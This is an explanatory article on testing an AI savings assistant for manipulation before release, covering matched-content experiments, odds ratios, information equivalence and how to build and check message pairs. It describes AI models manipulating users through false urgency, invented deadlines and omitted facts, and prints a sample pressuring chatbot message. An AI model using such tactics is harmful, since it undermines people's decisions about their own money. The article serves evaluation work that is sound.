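# Testing an AI model for manipulation before release: matched-content experiments and effect thresholds

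## What a manipulation test tries to find out

A manipulation test uses an experiment on people to measure whether the way a language model speaks changes what they decide. A developer can run one before releasing the model. Suppose a bank plans to launch a savings chatbot that runs on such a model, and two customers ask it about the same fund. Both learn that the fund charges 0.9% a year and could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year. One customer reads this in plain sentences. The other reads the same figures along with pressure to hurry, such as "now is the moment," "don't put this off" and "let's get it settled today." The urgency is false, because the fund is open all year on the same terms.

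A message's *content* is its facts, arguments, options and recommendation. Its *style* includes its tone, such as plain or urgent, and its framing, meaning whether it presents the same fact as a gain or a loss. A tester who keeps the content fixed and varies only the style can measure how much style alone affects people's choices. Keeping the content fixed takes some discipline. For example, if the assistant tried to sound urgent by writing that the fund closes at midnight, it would be adding a false fact, and any extra purchases might come from that fact rather than the tone.

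### Manipulation and its neighbours

Whether the hurried message counts as manipulation depends on the definition. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) proposed the definition that Google DeepMind later used as the basis for its own tests. The paper distinguishes persuasion, which a person can at least in theory resist, from coercion and exploitation. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as an imminent physical threat, and exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion may be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and heuristics (the shortcuts people use to decide quickly) or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's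 decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

The savings assistant could do any of these things. Threatening to freeze the customer's current account until she invests would be coercion, or close to it. The invented midnight deadline would be deception. Explaining how fees compound over twenty years is rational persuasion, whether or not she buys. The hurried message contains nothing false about the fund, but it fits the definition of manipulation because it pressures her without a factual reason and discourages her from comparing alternatives.

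Nudging is harder to classify. A nudge changes how the options are arranged, for example by ticking the fund's box on the form in advance. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. The 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which shares two authors with the 2026 paper, includes defaults and gain-or-loss framing in its map of persuasive mechanisms but classifies only some uses of them as manipulative. The table below condenses that map to the techniques a text-only model can use and includes the paper's ranking of each mechanism by risk of harm.

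| Mechanism | Techniques | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | believable falsehoods, unmarked synthetic content, posing as a human, fake expertise | higher |
| Manipulative strategies | pressure to conform, fearmongering and guilt, gaslighting (making people doubt their own grasp of reality), setting "us" against "them", scapegoating, threats, unsupported guarantees | higher |
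| Anthropomorphism | speaking as "I", human names and roles, simulated feelings | intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | politeness, claimed shared interests, mirroring, flattery, agreeing with users regardless of the truth, talk of a relationship | intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | anchoring on a first figure, defaults, decoy options, gain-or-loss framing, cherry-picking | intermediate |
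| Personalization | remembering details, adapting to a user's preferences, views, personality or mood | lower |

Akbulut and colleagues chose eight manipulative cues to track after consulting outside experts. One is "false urgency or scarcity", which they define as stressing a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity to press people to decide.

The ranking is inexact, as its creators acknowledge, and it should make testers careful about tone. Warmth and politeness build trust, and people who trust a speaker become more open to both good and bad arguments. If a warm assistant sells more of a fund than a cool one, that alone is not manipulation. The two kinds of persuasion also mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

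### Where philosophers disagree

The boundary is no clearer in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts into three rough families. Some writers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, for instance because the target never notices it. On that view the hurried message is a doubtful case, since anyone can see that it is hurried. But nagging and guilt trips are just as visible, and most people still call them manipulative. If the definition is widened to cover every non-rational influence, it becomes far too broad and counts even dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

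Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery, which leads the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. This account fits false urgency well but not open peer pressure. The remaining accounts treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. They cover peer pressure and nagging, though most of their proponents say they describe only some manipulation. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen doubt that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation.

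Framing is probably the most awkward case for a tester. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. The surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, and some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing the frame on purpose cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a packed subway car, where everybody bumps into everybody, but that does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door. Whoever is right, if every statement of a risk has some frame, then no version of the message is free of style, and the tester has to defend the choice of a "neutral" version for the experiment.

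Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. An algorithm that tries out variations of an interface and keeps whatever raises sales could end up creating false urgency that nobody asked for. Some would not call this manipulation. Others would drop the requirement of intent or blame a careless designer. The definition in El-Sayed and colleagues covers outputs and does not mention intent, so it can be applied to software whose intentions, if it has any, are unknown.

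Testers don't have to settle these disputes before running a test. Anne Barnhill, one of the philosophers the encyclopedia discusses, argues that in applied ethics, defining manipulation is often less important than identifying the specific feature people object to and judging whether that kind of influence is a problem. In the savings case, the tester identifies false urgency, gives reasons for calling it manipulative, and measures its effect, so readers who reject the label can still use the measurement.

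### What counts as harm, and what to measure

False urgency may wrong a customer even if she never loses any money. El-Sayed and colleagues call this *process harm*, in which the influence bypasses or overrides the person's reasoning, whatever she then decides. *Outcome harm* is a bad result, such as savings in a fund that does not suit her. Either can occur alone. The hurried customer may happen to choose a fund that is right for her. Honest reasons can also end badly, as when someone follows good nutritional advice and serves a child a meal containing an ingredient that no one present knew the child was allergic to.

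The 2024 paper concentrates on process harm, partly because outcomes vary widely between people. For example, advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Cohen, however, denies that manipulation is even typically bad and thinks much of it helps social life run smoothly. Unlike the paper, the European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, and its ban on manipulative techniques depends on significant harm.

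Comparing two groups of customers measures a *style effect*, the difference in stated decisions between people randomly assigned one style and people assigned the other, with the content the same. This does not by itself establish either kind of harm. To claim a *manipulation effect*, the tester must also show that the style uses a named manipulative technique and that it pushes people towards a choice they have reason to reject. The savings test could meet the second requirement by offering a cheaper fund with identical holdings next to the original, since hardly anyone has a good reason to pay more for the same shares.

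The two kinds of harm lead to separate measurements. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. *Efficacy* is how much the model changes what people believe or do. To estimate the assistant's propensity, a tester collects a large number of its conversations and counts those that contain false urgency. To estimate its efficacy, the tester needs people who make decisions, such as whether to buy. Akbulut and colleagues use propensity as a stand-in for process harm and efficacy as a stand-in for outcome harm, and in Google DeepMind's human studies they found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. An assistant can be pushy and ineffective, or very effective because it gives good reasons. They call the measure "persuasive" efficacy because it counts every change of mind, including those that honest argument produced.

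### How a randomized experiment works

If the bank used its existing records instead of running the experiment, the results could mislead it, because customers who got hurried replies may differ from those who got plain ones. Perhaps the assistant mostly hurries customers who hesitate, and those customers buy less whatever anyone writes to them. Comparing the two groups would then make urgency look less effective than it is, or even counterproductive.

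Random assignment removes this problem. The tester recruits, say, 2,000 people, and a computer assigns each at random, so that about half read the plain message and half the hurried one. Because assignment doesn't depend on age, wealth, temperament or any other trait, the groups are similar on average, even in traits nobody recorded. If their choices then differ by more than chance would explain, the message is the cause. People often call this design an A/B test, after the two versions.

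The tester makes two more decisions before the test begins. The first is the *baseline*, the condition against which the suspect version is compared. Here it is the plain message. Other tests compare a model with static text, an older model or a human persuader, and each comparison measures something different. If the baseline were a leaflet, a difference could come from the assistant's tone, its better arguments or the attention that a conversation demands. The second decision is the *outcome*, which the tester should define unambiguously in advance. Here it is whether the participant chose the fund.

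The result is an average over people. Nobody can observe what the same customer would have chosen if she had read the other message first, so the experiment cannot identify which people urgency swayed. The net effect can also be small because urgency wins over some people and puts others off, and these effects offset each other.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

If 30% of the plain group and 36% of the hurried group choose the fund, the simplest measure of the effect is the difference, 6 *percentage points*. For every 100 people who read the hurried message, about six more choose the fund than would have after the plain one. The relative increase is 20%, not 6%, because 6 is a fifth of 30.

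Research papers often report an *odds ratio* instead. The odds of an event are the share of people for whom it happens divided by the share for whom it does not. In this example:

- plain message: 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43
- hurried message: 0.36 / 0.64 ≈ 0.56
- odds ratio: (0.36 / 0.64) / (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.31

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 1.31 here is easy to misread as "31% more people", but the share of buyers rose by 20%. Readers also need to know the baseline rate to judge the practical importance of an odds ratio. If only 5% had chosen the fund after the plain message, the same ratio would mean that about 6.5% chose it after the hurried one, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points.

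An effect measured in percentage points can be multiplied directly by propensity. If the assistant used urgency in 5% of a million conversations about the fund, and this raised the purchase rate in those conversations by 6 percentage points, the 50,000 conversations would produce about 3,000 additional purchases. This estimate assumes that urgency works as well in ordinary use as it did in the experiment, which may not be true.

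### Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Before release, the developer controls everything that matters to the comparison: who sees which message, what the messages contain, and what counts as a decision. It can still change the model or hold it back, and several companies now have thresholds to apply at this stage. Automated tests are inexpensive at this point. El-Sayed and colleagues mention OpenAI's "Make Me Say", a game in which one model tries to get a second model, playing a human, to say a secret codeword without becoming suspicious. They recommend such automated tests as the main tool, with experiments on human participants to check whether the automated results reflect what people do.

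The developer cannot reproduce real stakes. Researchers cannot ethically talk participants out of their savings, so they use small bonuses and invented products, and tell participants the truth afterwards. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of its own studies, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. A short session also misses influence that builds up over weeks in steps too small to notice. El-Sayed and colleagues count this gradual influence among the reasons conversational AI carries a new kind of risk.

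Monitoring after release covers those long conversations, along with real money, users in distress and techniques that no tester thought of. User complaints can reveal cases too rare to appear among 2,000 participants. But monitoring finds harm only after someone has suffered it, and it usually lacks a comparison group. The bank sees that a customer bought the fund after a message urging her to hurry, but it can't tell whether she would have bought it anyway. It could restore the comparison by randomizing its customers, but that would mean deliberately exposing some of them to false urgency, with their savings at stake and probably without their consent.

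## What holding content constant isolates, and what it leaves out

Let Y(c, s) be a customer's decision after she reads a message with content c and style s. It equals 1 if she buys the fund and 0 if she doesn't. Write s₀ for the plain style and s₁ for the hurried one. For one customer and one content, the effect of style is Y(c, s₁) − Y(c, s₀). This is 1 if urgency wins her over, −1 if it puts her off, and 0 if she would have done the same either way. The style effect is the average of that difference over people and contents:

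style effect = average of [ Y(c, s₁) − Y(c, s₀) ]

With random assignment, the tester can estimate this average by subtracting the plain group's purchase rate from the hurried group's, but only if c is the same in both groups.

Suppose the bank instead compares its chatbot with a printed leaflet, and 41% of customers buy after the chatbot against 30% after the leaflet. Randomizing customers does nothing to make the messages alike. The chatbot may have supplied more facts, used four times as many words, answered questions and adopted a friendlier tone. Even if we ignore length and interactivity, the gap is a sum:

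Y(c₁, s₁) − Y(c₀, s₀) = [ Y(c₁, s₁) − Y(c₁, s₀) ] + [ Y(c₁, s₀) − Y(c₀, s₀) ]

The left-hand bracket changes only the style and the right-hand bracket only the content. The experiment measures only their sum, 11 percentage points. The style effect could be 11 points, zero, or −3 with better facts contributing 14. Length and interactivity would each add another unknown. A bank can still use the leaflet comparison to estimate what replacing its leaflets would do to sales, but not to decide whether to change the chatbot's tone.

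### Crossing content with style

The formula averages over contents, which can hide large differences between them. A two-by-two design crosses weak and strong content with neutral and manipulative style, and randomly assigns each participant to one of the four combinations. In the savings case, the assistant always recommends the bank's own fund, and customers can also see a rival fund with identical holdings. When the content is weak, the bank's fund charges 0.9% a year and the rival charges 0.3%; when it is strong, the fees are reversed. All four messages state both fees. The invented figures below show the share of customers who buy the bank's fund.

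| | Neutral style | Urgent style | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak content | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Strong content | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Content effect | 40 points | 28 points | |

Urgency matters here only when the case for the fund is weak. A tester who had written only one matched pair, with strong content, would have found no effect and might have cleared the assistant. Weighting the strong and weak content equally gives a style effect of 6 points. If nine in ten of the assistant's real recommendations are sound, the average effect in real use falls to 1.2 points, but urgency still makes customers who get the unsound ones 12 points more likely to accept them. A report of a style effect therefore needs to state which contents were tested and how they were weighted.

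*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports a real experiment on investment advice with a similar structure. 240 American investors ranked three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with an AI model, and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. In half the conversations it matched its reply length, punctuation, tone and hedging to the participant's personality; in the other half it used flat, plain statements. Independently, in half the conversations it tied its arguments to the participant's job, age, income and values. The prompt fixed a six-step argument and restricted the model to the facts on display. According to two other AI models that read the transcripts, the amount of evidence used was equivalent across conditions.

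Matching the manner had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the manner was matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested, and rankings moved no closer to the model's. The 120 people in each group may have been too few to detect a modest effect. The personal framing, however, raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the model's ranking.

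It is hard to decide whether that framing is style or content. The facts about the companies stayed the same, but telling someone near retirement that a steady drug maker suits a person with ten working years left gives her a reason that the flat version lacks. Testers would report a substantial style effect if they classed this as style, but no reliable style effect if they classed it as content. They need to define the boundary between the two before the data come in and tell readers where it is.

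Content is also harder to hold constant in a conversation, because style can change what people say back. Rahman and colleagues found that conversations with the matched manner were slightly shorter, averaging 11.5 messages compared with 12.7. If a hurried assistant discourages questions, its users learn less, and the content they receive differs from what the tester planned.

### What readers infer from tone

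Two messages can state the same facts and still lead readers to different beliefs. A customer who is told to hurry may reason that advisers hurry people when a price is about to rise, and conclude that this adviser knows of a coming rise.

Psychologists ran into this problem with framing. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that two frames are properly equivalent only if the speaker's choice between them gives a listener no information relevant to her decision. They called this *information equivalence*. Ground beef that is "75% lean" is logically the same as beef that is "25% fat", but a shopper may take "75% lean" as a hint that beef is usually less lean than that, in which case she is responding to more than a pleasant word.

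*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that people make such inferences. In its first experiment, 597 American adults read a report that girls and boys perform equally well at maths. One version said that girls do as well as boys, the other that boys do as well as girls. The group named second sounds like the standard. The researchers then asked which sex is naturally more skilled. Among the 29% of participants who did not cite the key sentences as influential, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did cite them, the gap was smaller, at 51% against 29%. People who did better on a separate test of reading such implications were more likely to favour the group that the wording set up as the standard, so for them at least part of the framing effect came from understanding language well.

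Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, turned the idea into a condition that a tester can check. Let Z be the randomly assigned wording and B a reader's beliefs about everything the wording was not supposed to change. Information equivalence requires, for every reader,

B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Their main example was a survey that asked 3,080 Americans about a country building nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy, and others that it was not. Those who read the "democracy" version were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, though the basic text mentioned none of this. Any difference between the two groups in support for an attack could then reflect those beliefs as well as the word "democracy".

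The check is a *placebo test*, a question about something the wording should leave unchanged. After participants in the savings experiment choose, the tester could ask whether they expect the fund's price to rise soon, whether they expect it to stay open, and whether the assistant seemed to know something it hadn't mentioned. If answers differ between the plain and hurried groups, the two messages are not information equivalent.

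Preventing the problem is harder. In the nuclear survey, asking people to treat the scenario as abstract made little difference. Specifying the country's trade and alliances reduced the imbalance on those points and closely related ones, but not on religion or wealth. A story in which chance decided the regime worked best. In it, a would-be assassin's bullet either killed an elected president or only wounded him. All three versions led to the same broad conclusion about democracies and war, so a violation does not always overturn a finding.

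Both remedies that helped could be adapted to the savings test. The tester could state in both messages that the fund is open all year on the same terms. The hurried group would then have less reason to imagine a deadline, though they might still imagine a price rise. Or the tester could tell everyone that a computer picked the assistant's tone at random, so that the tone carries no information about the fund. But real customers never get that notice, so the test would measure responses in an unusual situation. Dafoe and colleagues have a similar worry about their assassination story, which may apply only to fragile democracies.

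If the bank wants to know how many extra sales hurried replies would produce, it should include sales to customers who infer that the price is about to rise, because real customers will draw that inference too. If the bank or its critics want to claim that urgency works by cutting thought short, they have to rule out the inference as the explanation. A customer who buys because she inferred a coming price rise did reason, but from a false signal. The message is then closer to deception than to pressure, though that does little to excuse it.

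### Hidden features of the text

Messages can also differ in ways that neither the tester nor the reader has noticed. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), Fong and Grimmer start from the fact that a researcher can change a message's tone only by changing its words. Changing the words may also alter the message's length, complexity, specificity or confidence. For example, urgent sentences tend to be short. If customers buy more after short messages, the tester will mistake the effect of brevity for an effect of urgency.

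Randomizing who reads which text does not remove bias from a hidden feature of the texts, as an invented example in the paper shows. In the example, negative political advertisements reduce turnout by 8 points, but they also differ from other advertisements in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too. Comparing randomly assigned readers gives a reduction of 10.7 points, a third too large. The comparison is right only if the hidden feature is equally common in both sets of texts or has no effect on the outcome.

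This problem is separate from information equivalence and needs a different remedy, because it lies in the text itself rather than in what readers infer from it. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many versions of each message instead of one. They reviewed 29 survey experiments with text in two leading political science journals and found that 97% used a single text per condition. A result from a single pair may also hold only for that pair, for the same reason that the strong-content pair in the table above gave a misleading zero.

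The researchers tried the remedy on a question about the Hong Kong protests, using 100 versions of a passage about America's commitment to the city, mixed at random with other arguments. The passage raised support for helping the protesters by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale in 2019 and by 2.7 points in a 2020 repeat. Many of the texts mentioned dates, which might have reminded readers of American dominance. Because the dates varied across versions, the researchers could adjust for them without running a new experiment, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

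However, testers can control for too much. Exclamation marks in a hurried message are part of what makes it hurried, so controlling for them would remove some of the effect the tester wants to measure. Testers who search the results for suspicious features may also mistake chance patterns for causes. To reduce this risk, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, propose splitting the sample, finding features in one part and estimating their effects in the other.

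A tester who asks a language model to write the hurried version should be especially careful, because the model may change the content too. In a user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy reliance on a model raised the share of neutral essays by 68.9% compared with a group that had no model, and essays that models had only edited showed similar trends. Rewriting can leave content largely intact, though. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), AI systems decided on remedies for complaints that had been rewritten in the voices of different personas. Persona explained about 73% of the variation in vocabulary but at most 2.3% of the variation in any broad measure of content. Those measures could miss a single changed fact, so the study tested the fidelity of the rewrites separately. If a rewrite changed even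 one fee in a savings message, the two versions would no longer have the same content.

### Manipulation through facts and omissions

The main objection to matched tests is that much manipulation works through content. An assistant can invent a deadline, quote only a fund's best five years, or leave out an identical fund at a third of the price. If the plain and hurried messages both omit the cheaper fund, the style effect may well be zero even though both groups make the same bad purchase, because the test is designed to hold content constant. This gap is serious because relevant facts and evidence are central to how AI models persuade, according to earlier research that Rahman and colleagues review.

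The reply is to add groups in which the content varies and the style does not:

| Group | Content | Style | What comparison with the full, plain version measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, plain | both fees, gains and losses | plain | (baseline) |
| Full, urgent | the same | urgent | effect of style |
| Selective, plain | true facts, but no mention of the cheaper fund's fee | plain | effect of omission |
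| False, plain | all the facts, plus an invented midnight deadline | plain | effect of falsehood |

A fifth group, selective and urgent, would show whether hurry makes an omission more effective by discouraging people from looking for what is missing.

The added groups need a standard of completeness, because every short message leaves something out. The tester can set one by listing in advance the facts that bear on the choice. Any reasonable list for two identical funds would include both fees, but people could dispute the list for a decision about surgery or a career. These groups also test only the omissions that the tester thought of. A model writing freely might leave out the losses when writing to a nervous customer and the fees when writing to a thrifty one. To catch that, the tester has to let the model write its own messages and compare the transcripts with the list.

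A style effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model does not manipulate, but the matched test is still useful. A fact-checker can find an invented deadline by reading the transcripts, and it is a good reason to fix the assistant even if it doesn't lead to any sales. A brisk tone may be harmless, and a developer can hardly judge how much it matters without knowing how it affects decisions, which the matched test measures.

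### From a style effect to a manipulation effect

Suppose the bank rewrites the plain message in shorter, clearer sentences, keeps every fact, and sees purchases rise from 30% to 36%. Urgency produced the same 6-point style effect in the earlier example. But if more people bought because they understood the fee, the new style helped them. A friendly tone could also help a nervous customer.

Offering people the more expensive of two identical funds separates some of these cases, because buying it is clearly a mistake. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose stocks that an investor could sensibly rank in any order, so their task shows that personal framing influenced people but can't show whether it led them into a mistake.

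The tester should also measure understanding. If hurried readers remember the fee less accurately, spend less time on the alternatives or never open the rival fund's page, that supports the claim that urgency impaired their decision. If they understand everything just as well and still buy the more expensive fund, something else probably explains their choice. Perhaps they inferred that the price would rise, which the placebo questions may reveal.

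The two-by-two table also shows how style changes customers' sensitivity to the quality of a recommendation. Purchases were 40 points higher with strong content than with weak content in the neutral style, but only 28 points higher with urgency. A style that improves understanding should widen this gap. If clear sentences lowered purchases of the bank's fund from 20% to 14% when the content was weak and raised them from 60% to 68% when it was strong, the average style effect would be only 1 point, but the gap would grow to 54. The gap is not conclusive evidence of manipulation or its absence, because pressure that raised purchases equally for weak and strong content would leave it unchanged and still push some people into the more expensive fund.

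Participants' opinions of the assistant are poor evidence of whether it manipulated them. In the stock experiment, personal framing changed rankings without any detectable change in seven ratings of the assistant, including its trustworthiness and the quality of its answers. People did report feeling more influenced, but that doesn't distinguish manipulation from good advice, which also influences people.

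*DeliberationBench* (2026) judges whether influence is legitimate in a different way. It compares how people's policy views change after talking to a language model with how they change in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue with balanced information before answering again. If the changes agree, that is some evidence that the model moves people roughly as informed discussion would. But the control group chatted with a model about travel, so the measured change combines the effects of facts, arguments and style. The benchmark could therefore provide evidence about whether a model's influence as a whole is legitimate, but it could not settle whether a particular tone was manipulative.

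## Building matched messages and matched conversations

A tester can easily write one matched pair (the same content in two styles) by hand. For a hundred pairs, the tester will want to use a language model for the rewriting and will then have to check the output.

### Writing a pair

The starting point is a source answer, a reply that the savings assistant gave or plausibly would give to a customer's question. The tester breaks it into claims, each short enough to be true or false on its own, and adds the options and the recommendation. For a customer who asks where to put her savings, the list might be:

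1. The bank's fund charges 0.9% a year.
2. The customer would see the bank's fund in the same app as her current account.
3. The rival fund holds the same shares.
4. The rival fund charges 0.3% a year.
5. Either fund could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year.
6. Both funds are open all year on the same terms.
7. The customer can buy the bank's fund, buy the rival fund or leave the money in her savings account.
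8. The assistant recommends the bank's fund.

The case for the bank's fund is deliberately weak, since its only advantage is the app. Once the list is final, no version of the message may add to it or leave anything out.

The plain version could read:

> I recommend the bank's fund. It charges 0.9% a year, and you would see it in the same app as your current account. The rival fund holds the same shares and charges 0.3% a year. Either fund could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year. Both funds are open all year on the same terms. You can buy the bank's fund, buy the rival fund or leave the money in your savings account.

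And the urgent version:

> Let's get this settled today! I recommend the bank's fund. It charges 0.9% a year, and you would see it in the same app as your current account. The rival fund holds the same shares and charges 0.3% a year. Either fund could lose a quarter of its value in a bad year. Both funds are open all year on the same terms. Come on, don't put this off! You can buy the bank's fund, buy the rival fund or leave the money in your savings account.

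Both versions have 87 words, and six of their eight sentences are identical. In one version, the remaining two sentences carry all the urgency. In the other, they are signposts with no information about the funds. "Don't put this off" is a command, so it can't be true or false. "Now is the moment" would be riskier, because it asserts that today is better than other days. Someone could still object that telling a customer to settle the matter today is a recommendation about timing, and therefore content, so the tester has to decide in advance how to classify it. Here the list fixes which fund the assistant recommends, and pressure about when to decide counts as style.

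Two sentences add only a little urgency. Letting the model rewrite all eight would strengthen the contrast, but it would also make the model more likely to omit a fact.

### Instructing the model that rewrites

Researchers who use models for this kind of rewriting usually specify what the model must preserve. In *VoirDire* (2026), a prompt for shortening reviews instructs the model to keep "every fact, number, name and claim" and add nothing new. Style instructions can undermine such a rule. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) instructs a model to write warm and cold versions of a text that preserve all its ideas and arguments, but also to include "hopeful perspectives" in the warm one. The rewriting prompt in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) requires the model to preserve factual details and offer "sincere reassurance". In a message about a fund that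 could lose a quarter of its value, hope and reassurance would add claims about the customer's money.

Even a careful prompt won't stop every unwanted change. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models from three providers rewrote personal stories with longer words, more punctuation, and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of") and first-person pronouns. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced these changes by only about a third. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) uses a stricter instruction, to change nothing else even if the result sounds unnatural. That instruction wouldn't suit the savings test, because the urgent message could end up sounding more awkward than the plain one, and the two would then differ in more than urgency.

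A better defence is to put both versions through the same rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, worked out a way to do this while studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They wanted to know how much a trait such as positive sentiment raised the score. But when GPT-4o rewrote a text to change its sentiment, it nearly always corrected the typos too, so comparing the original with the rewrite would credit sentiment with the effect of better spelling. They therefore had the model rewrite the rewrite back to the original sentiment, and compared the two rewritten texts. If y is the assistant's plain source answer and R(y, style) is the model's rewrite of it, the tester would compare

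R(y, urgent) with R(R(y, urgent), plain)

instead of comparing R(y, urgent) with y. Neither text now has typos.

Reber and colleagues proved that this gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect must add to the effect of the trait. Either assumption could fail in the savings test. Urgency may look like a scam in a message full of typos and merely brisk in a clean one, so its effect may differ between the cleaned-up texts and the originals. A model is also more likely to invent a deadline when asked for urgency than when asked for plainness. Rewriting the message back could then leave the same false deadline in both versions, so the tester still has to check both against the claim list.

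### Checking and freezing the set

The check on meaning runs in both directions. The tester first takes each statement in the urgent message and has a second model, or a person, judge whether the plain message supports it. This catches additions. Then the tester takes each statement in the plain message and checks it against the urgent one, which catches omissions. Suppose the rewriting model had put these two sentences in the urgent version:

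> Act now while the bank's fund is still open!

> Either fund could dip in a bad year.

"Act now" would pass on its own because it is a command, but "while the bank's fund is still open" implies that the fund is about to close. The plain message doesn't support that, and item 6 on the list contradicts it. The other sentence fails because it omits information rather than adding it, so the customer never learns that the loss could reach a quarter.

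A customer may infer a deadline even from a bare "act now", so the tester still needs the placebo questions.

The two versions should also match in length and reading level. *VoirDire* sets limits on length and on how many words the two versions must share, depending on the kind of rewrite. Reading-level formulas mostly measure word and sentence length, so short exclamations make an urgent message score as easier to read. In the pair above, the short signposts in the plain version offset this.

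People then read the pairs. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) lists human annotation among the ways to confirm that a rewrite changed only what it should. The raters shouldn't know the purpose of the experiment or which version is suspected of manipulation. *AuthorMix* (2026), a study of software that imitates authors' styles, offers a usable format. Raters saw 20 pairs of texts in about 25 minutes and marked whether each rewrite fully preserved the meaning, partly preserved it or substantially changed it. They also matched the rewrite to one of two authors, labelled only A and B in random order, using five sample sentences from each. For the savings test, raters would judge whether either message contains information the other doesn't, and which one puts more pressure on the customer.

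Raters will not always agree on whether two versions match. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims it had changed. A majority vote could therefore let through a pair that one careful reader had good reason to reject. Dropping every pair that any rater objects to is safer, but it discards many pairs. Researchers can also show each rater only one version and ask factual questions, such as what the fund costs and when it closes. If the answers differ between versions, the information differs too, even if raters who compare the texts side by side think they match.

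The tester discards the failures and records how many there were and why they failed. If a third of the urgent rewrites contained invented deadlines, that is worth reporting in itself, because the same model may invent deadlines for customers. Before anyone takes part, the tester freezes the set by publishing or depositing the exact texts and the exclusion rules. Otherwise a developer could look at the results and find a reason to drop the pairs with the largest effects.

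### Why one pair is not enough

Even when a pair of messages passes every check, testing it shows only the effect of that pair. An experiment with 20,000 participants can measure that effect precisely, but a tester who generalizes from it assumes that other urgent messages would work the same way.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers on language would test a handful of words, treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, and forget that the words were a sample too. Let τ be the average style effect over all the messages the assistant might write, and let pair j have the effect τ + uⱼ, where uⱼ is that pair's departure from the average. If the pairs vary with standard deviation σ and the tester uses m of them, then roughly

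variance of the estimated style effect = σ² / m + error from sampling people

Recruiting more people reduces the error from sampling people but does not reduce σ²/m, the variance from sampling message pairs. Suppose urgency has no effect on average, but the effect in a single pair typically differs from zero by 4 percentage points, and the tester happens to pick a pair in which urgency raises purchases by 4 points. With 10,000 people in each group, the error from sampling people is only about 0.65 points, so the evidence looks overwhelming even though urgency has no effect in general. With 25 pairs, the average effect would typically differ from zero by only 4/√25 = 0.8 points.

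Analysing the data as if the messages did not vary can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore variation between either items or people gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. For a test with an intended false positive rate of 5%, that means at least half the time. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, recommended mixed models, which treat both participants and messages as samples and estimate how much each varies.

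A tester who wants to generalize beyond the chosen messages has to include uⱼ from the formula, the variation in the effect from one message to another. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six quiz questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Their statistical model treated the questions as random and allowed some to be harder than others, but it assumed that warmth had the same effect on every question. Even if the model had let that effect vary, six questions are too few to estimate the variation well.

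The source answers also need to represent the conversations the test is about. The bank could list the questions customers asked in a pilot, group them by product and by the quality of the assistant's advice, and draw at random within each group. A hundred paraphrases of one answer would hardly be better than a single pair. Discarding failed rewrites can also skew the sample. If urgent rewrites of answers about fixed-rate bonds usually fail because those bonds really have deadlines, the remaining pairs will provide little evidence about bonds, and the tester should report that.

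### When the customer can reply

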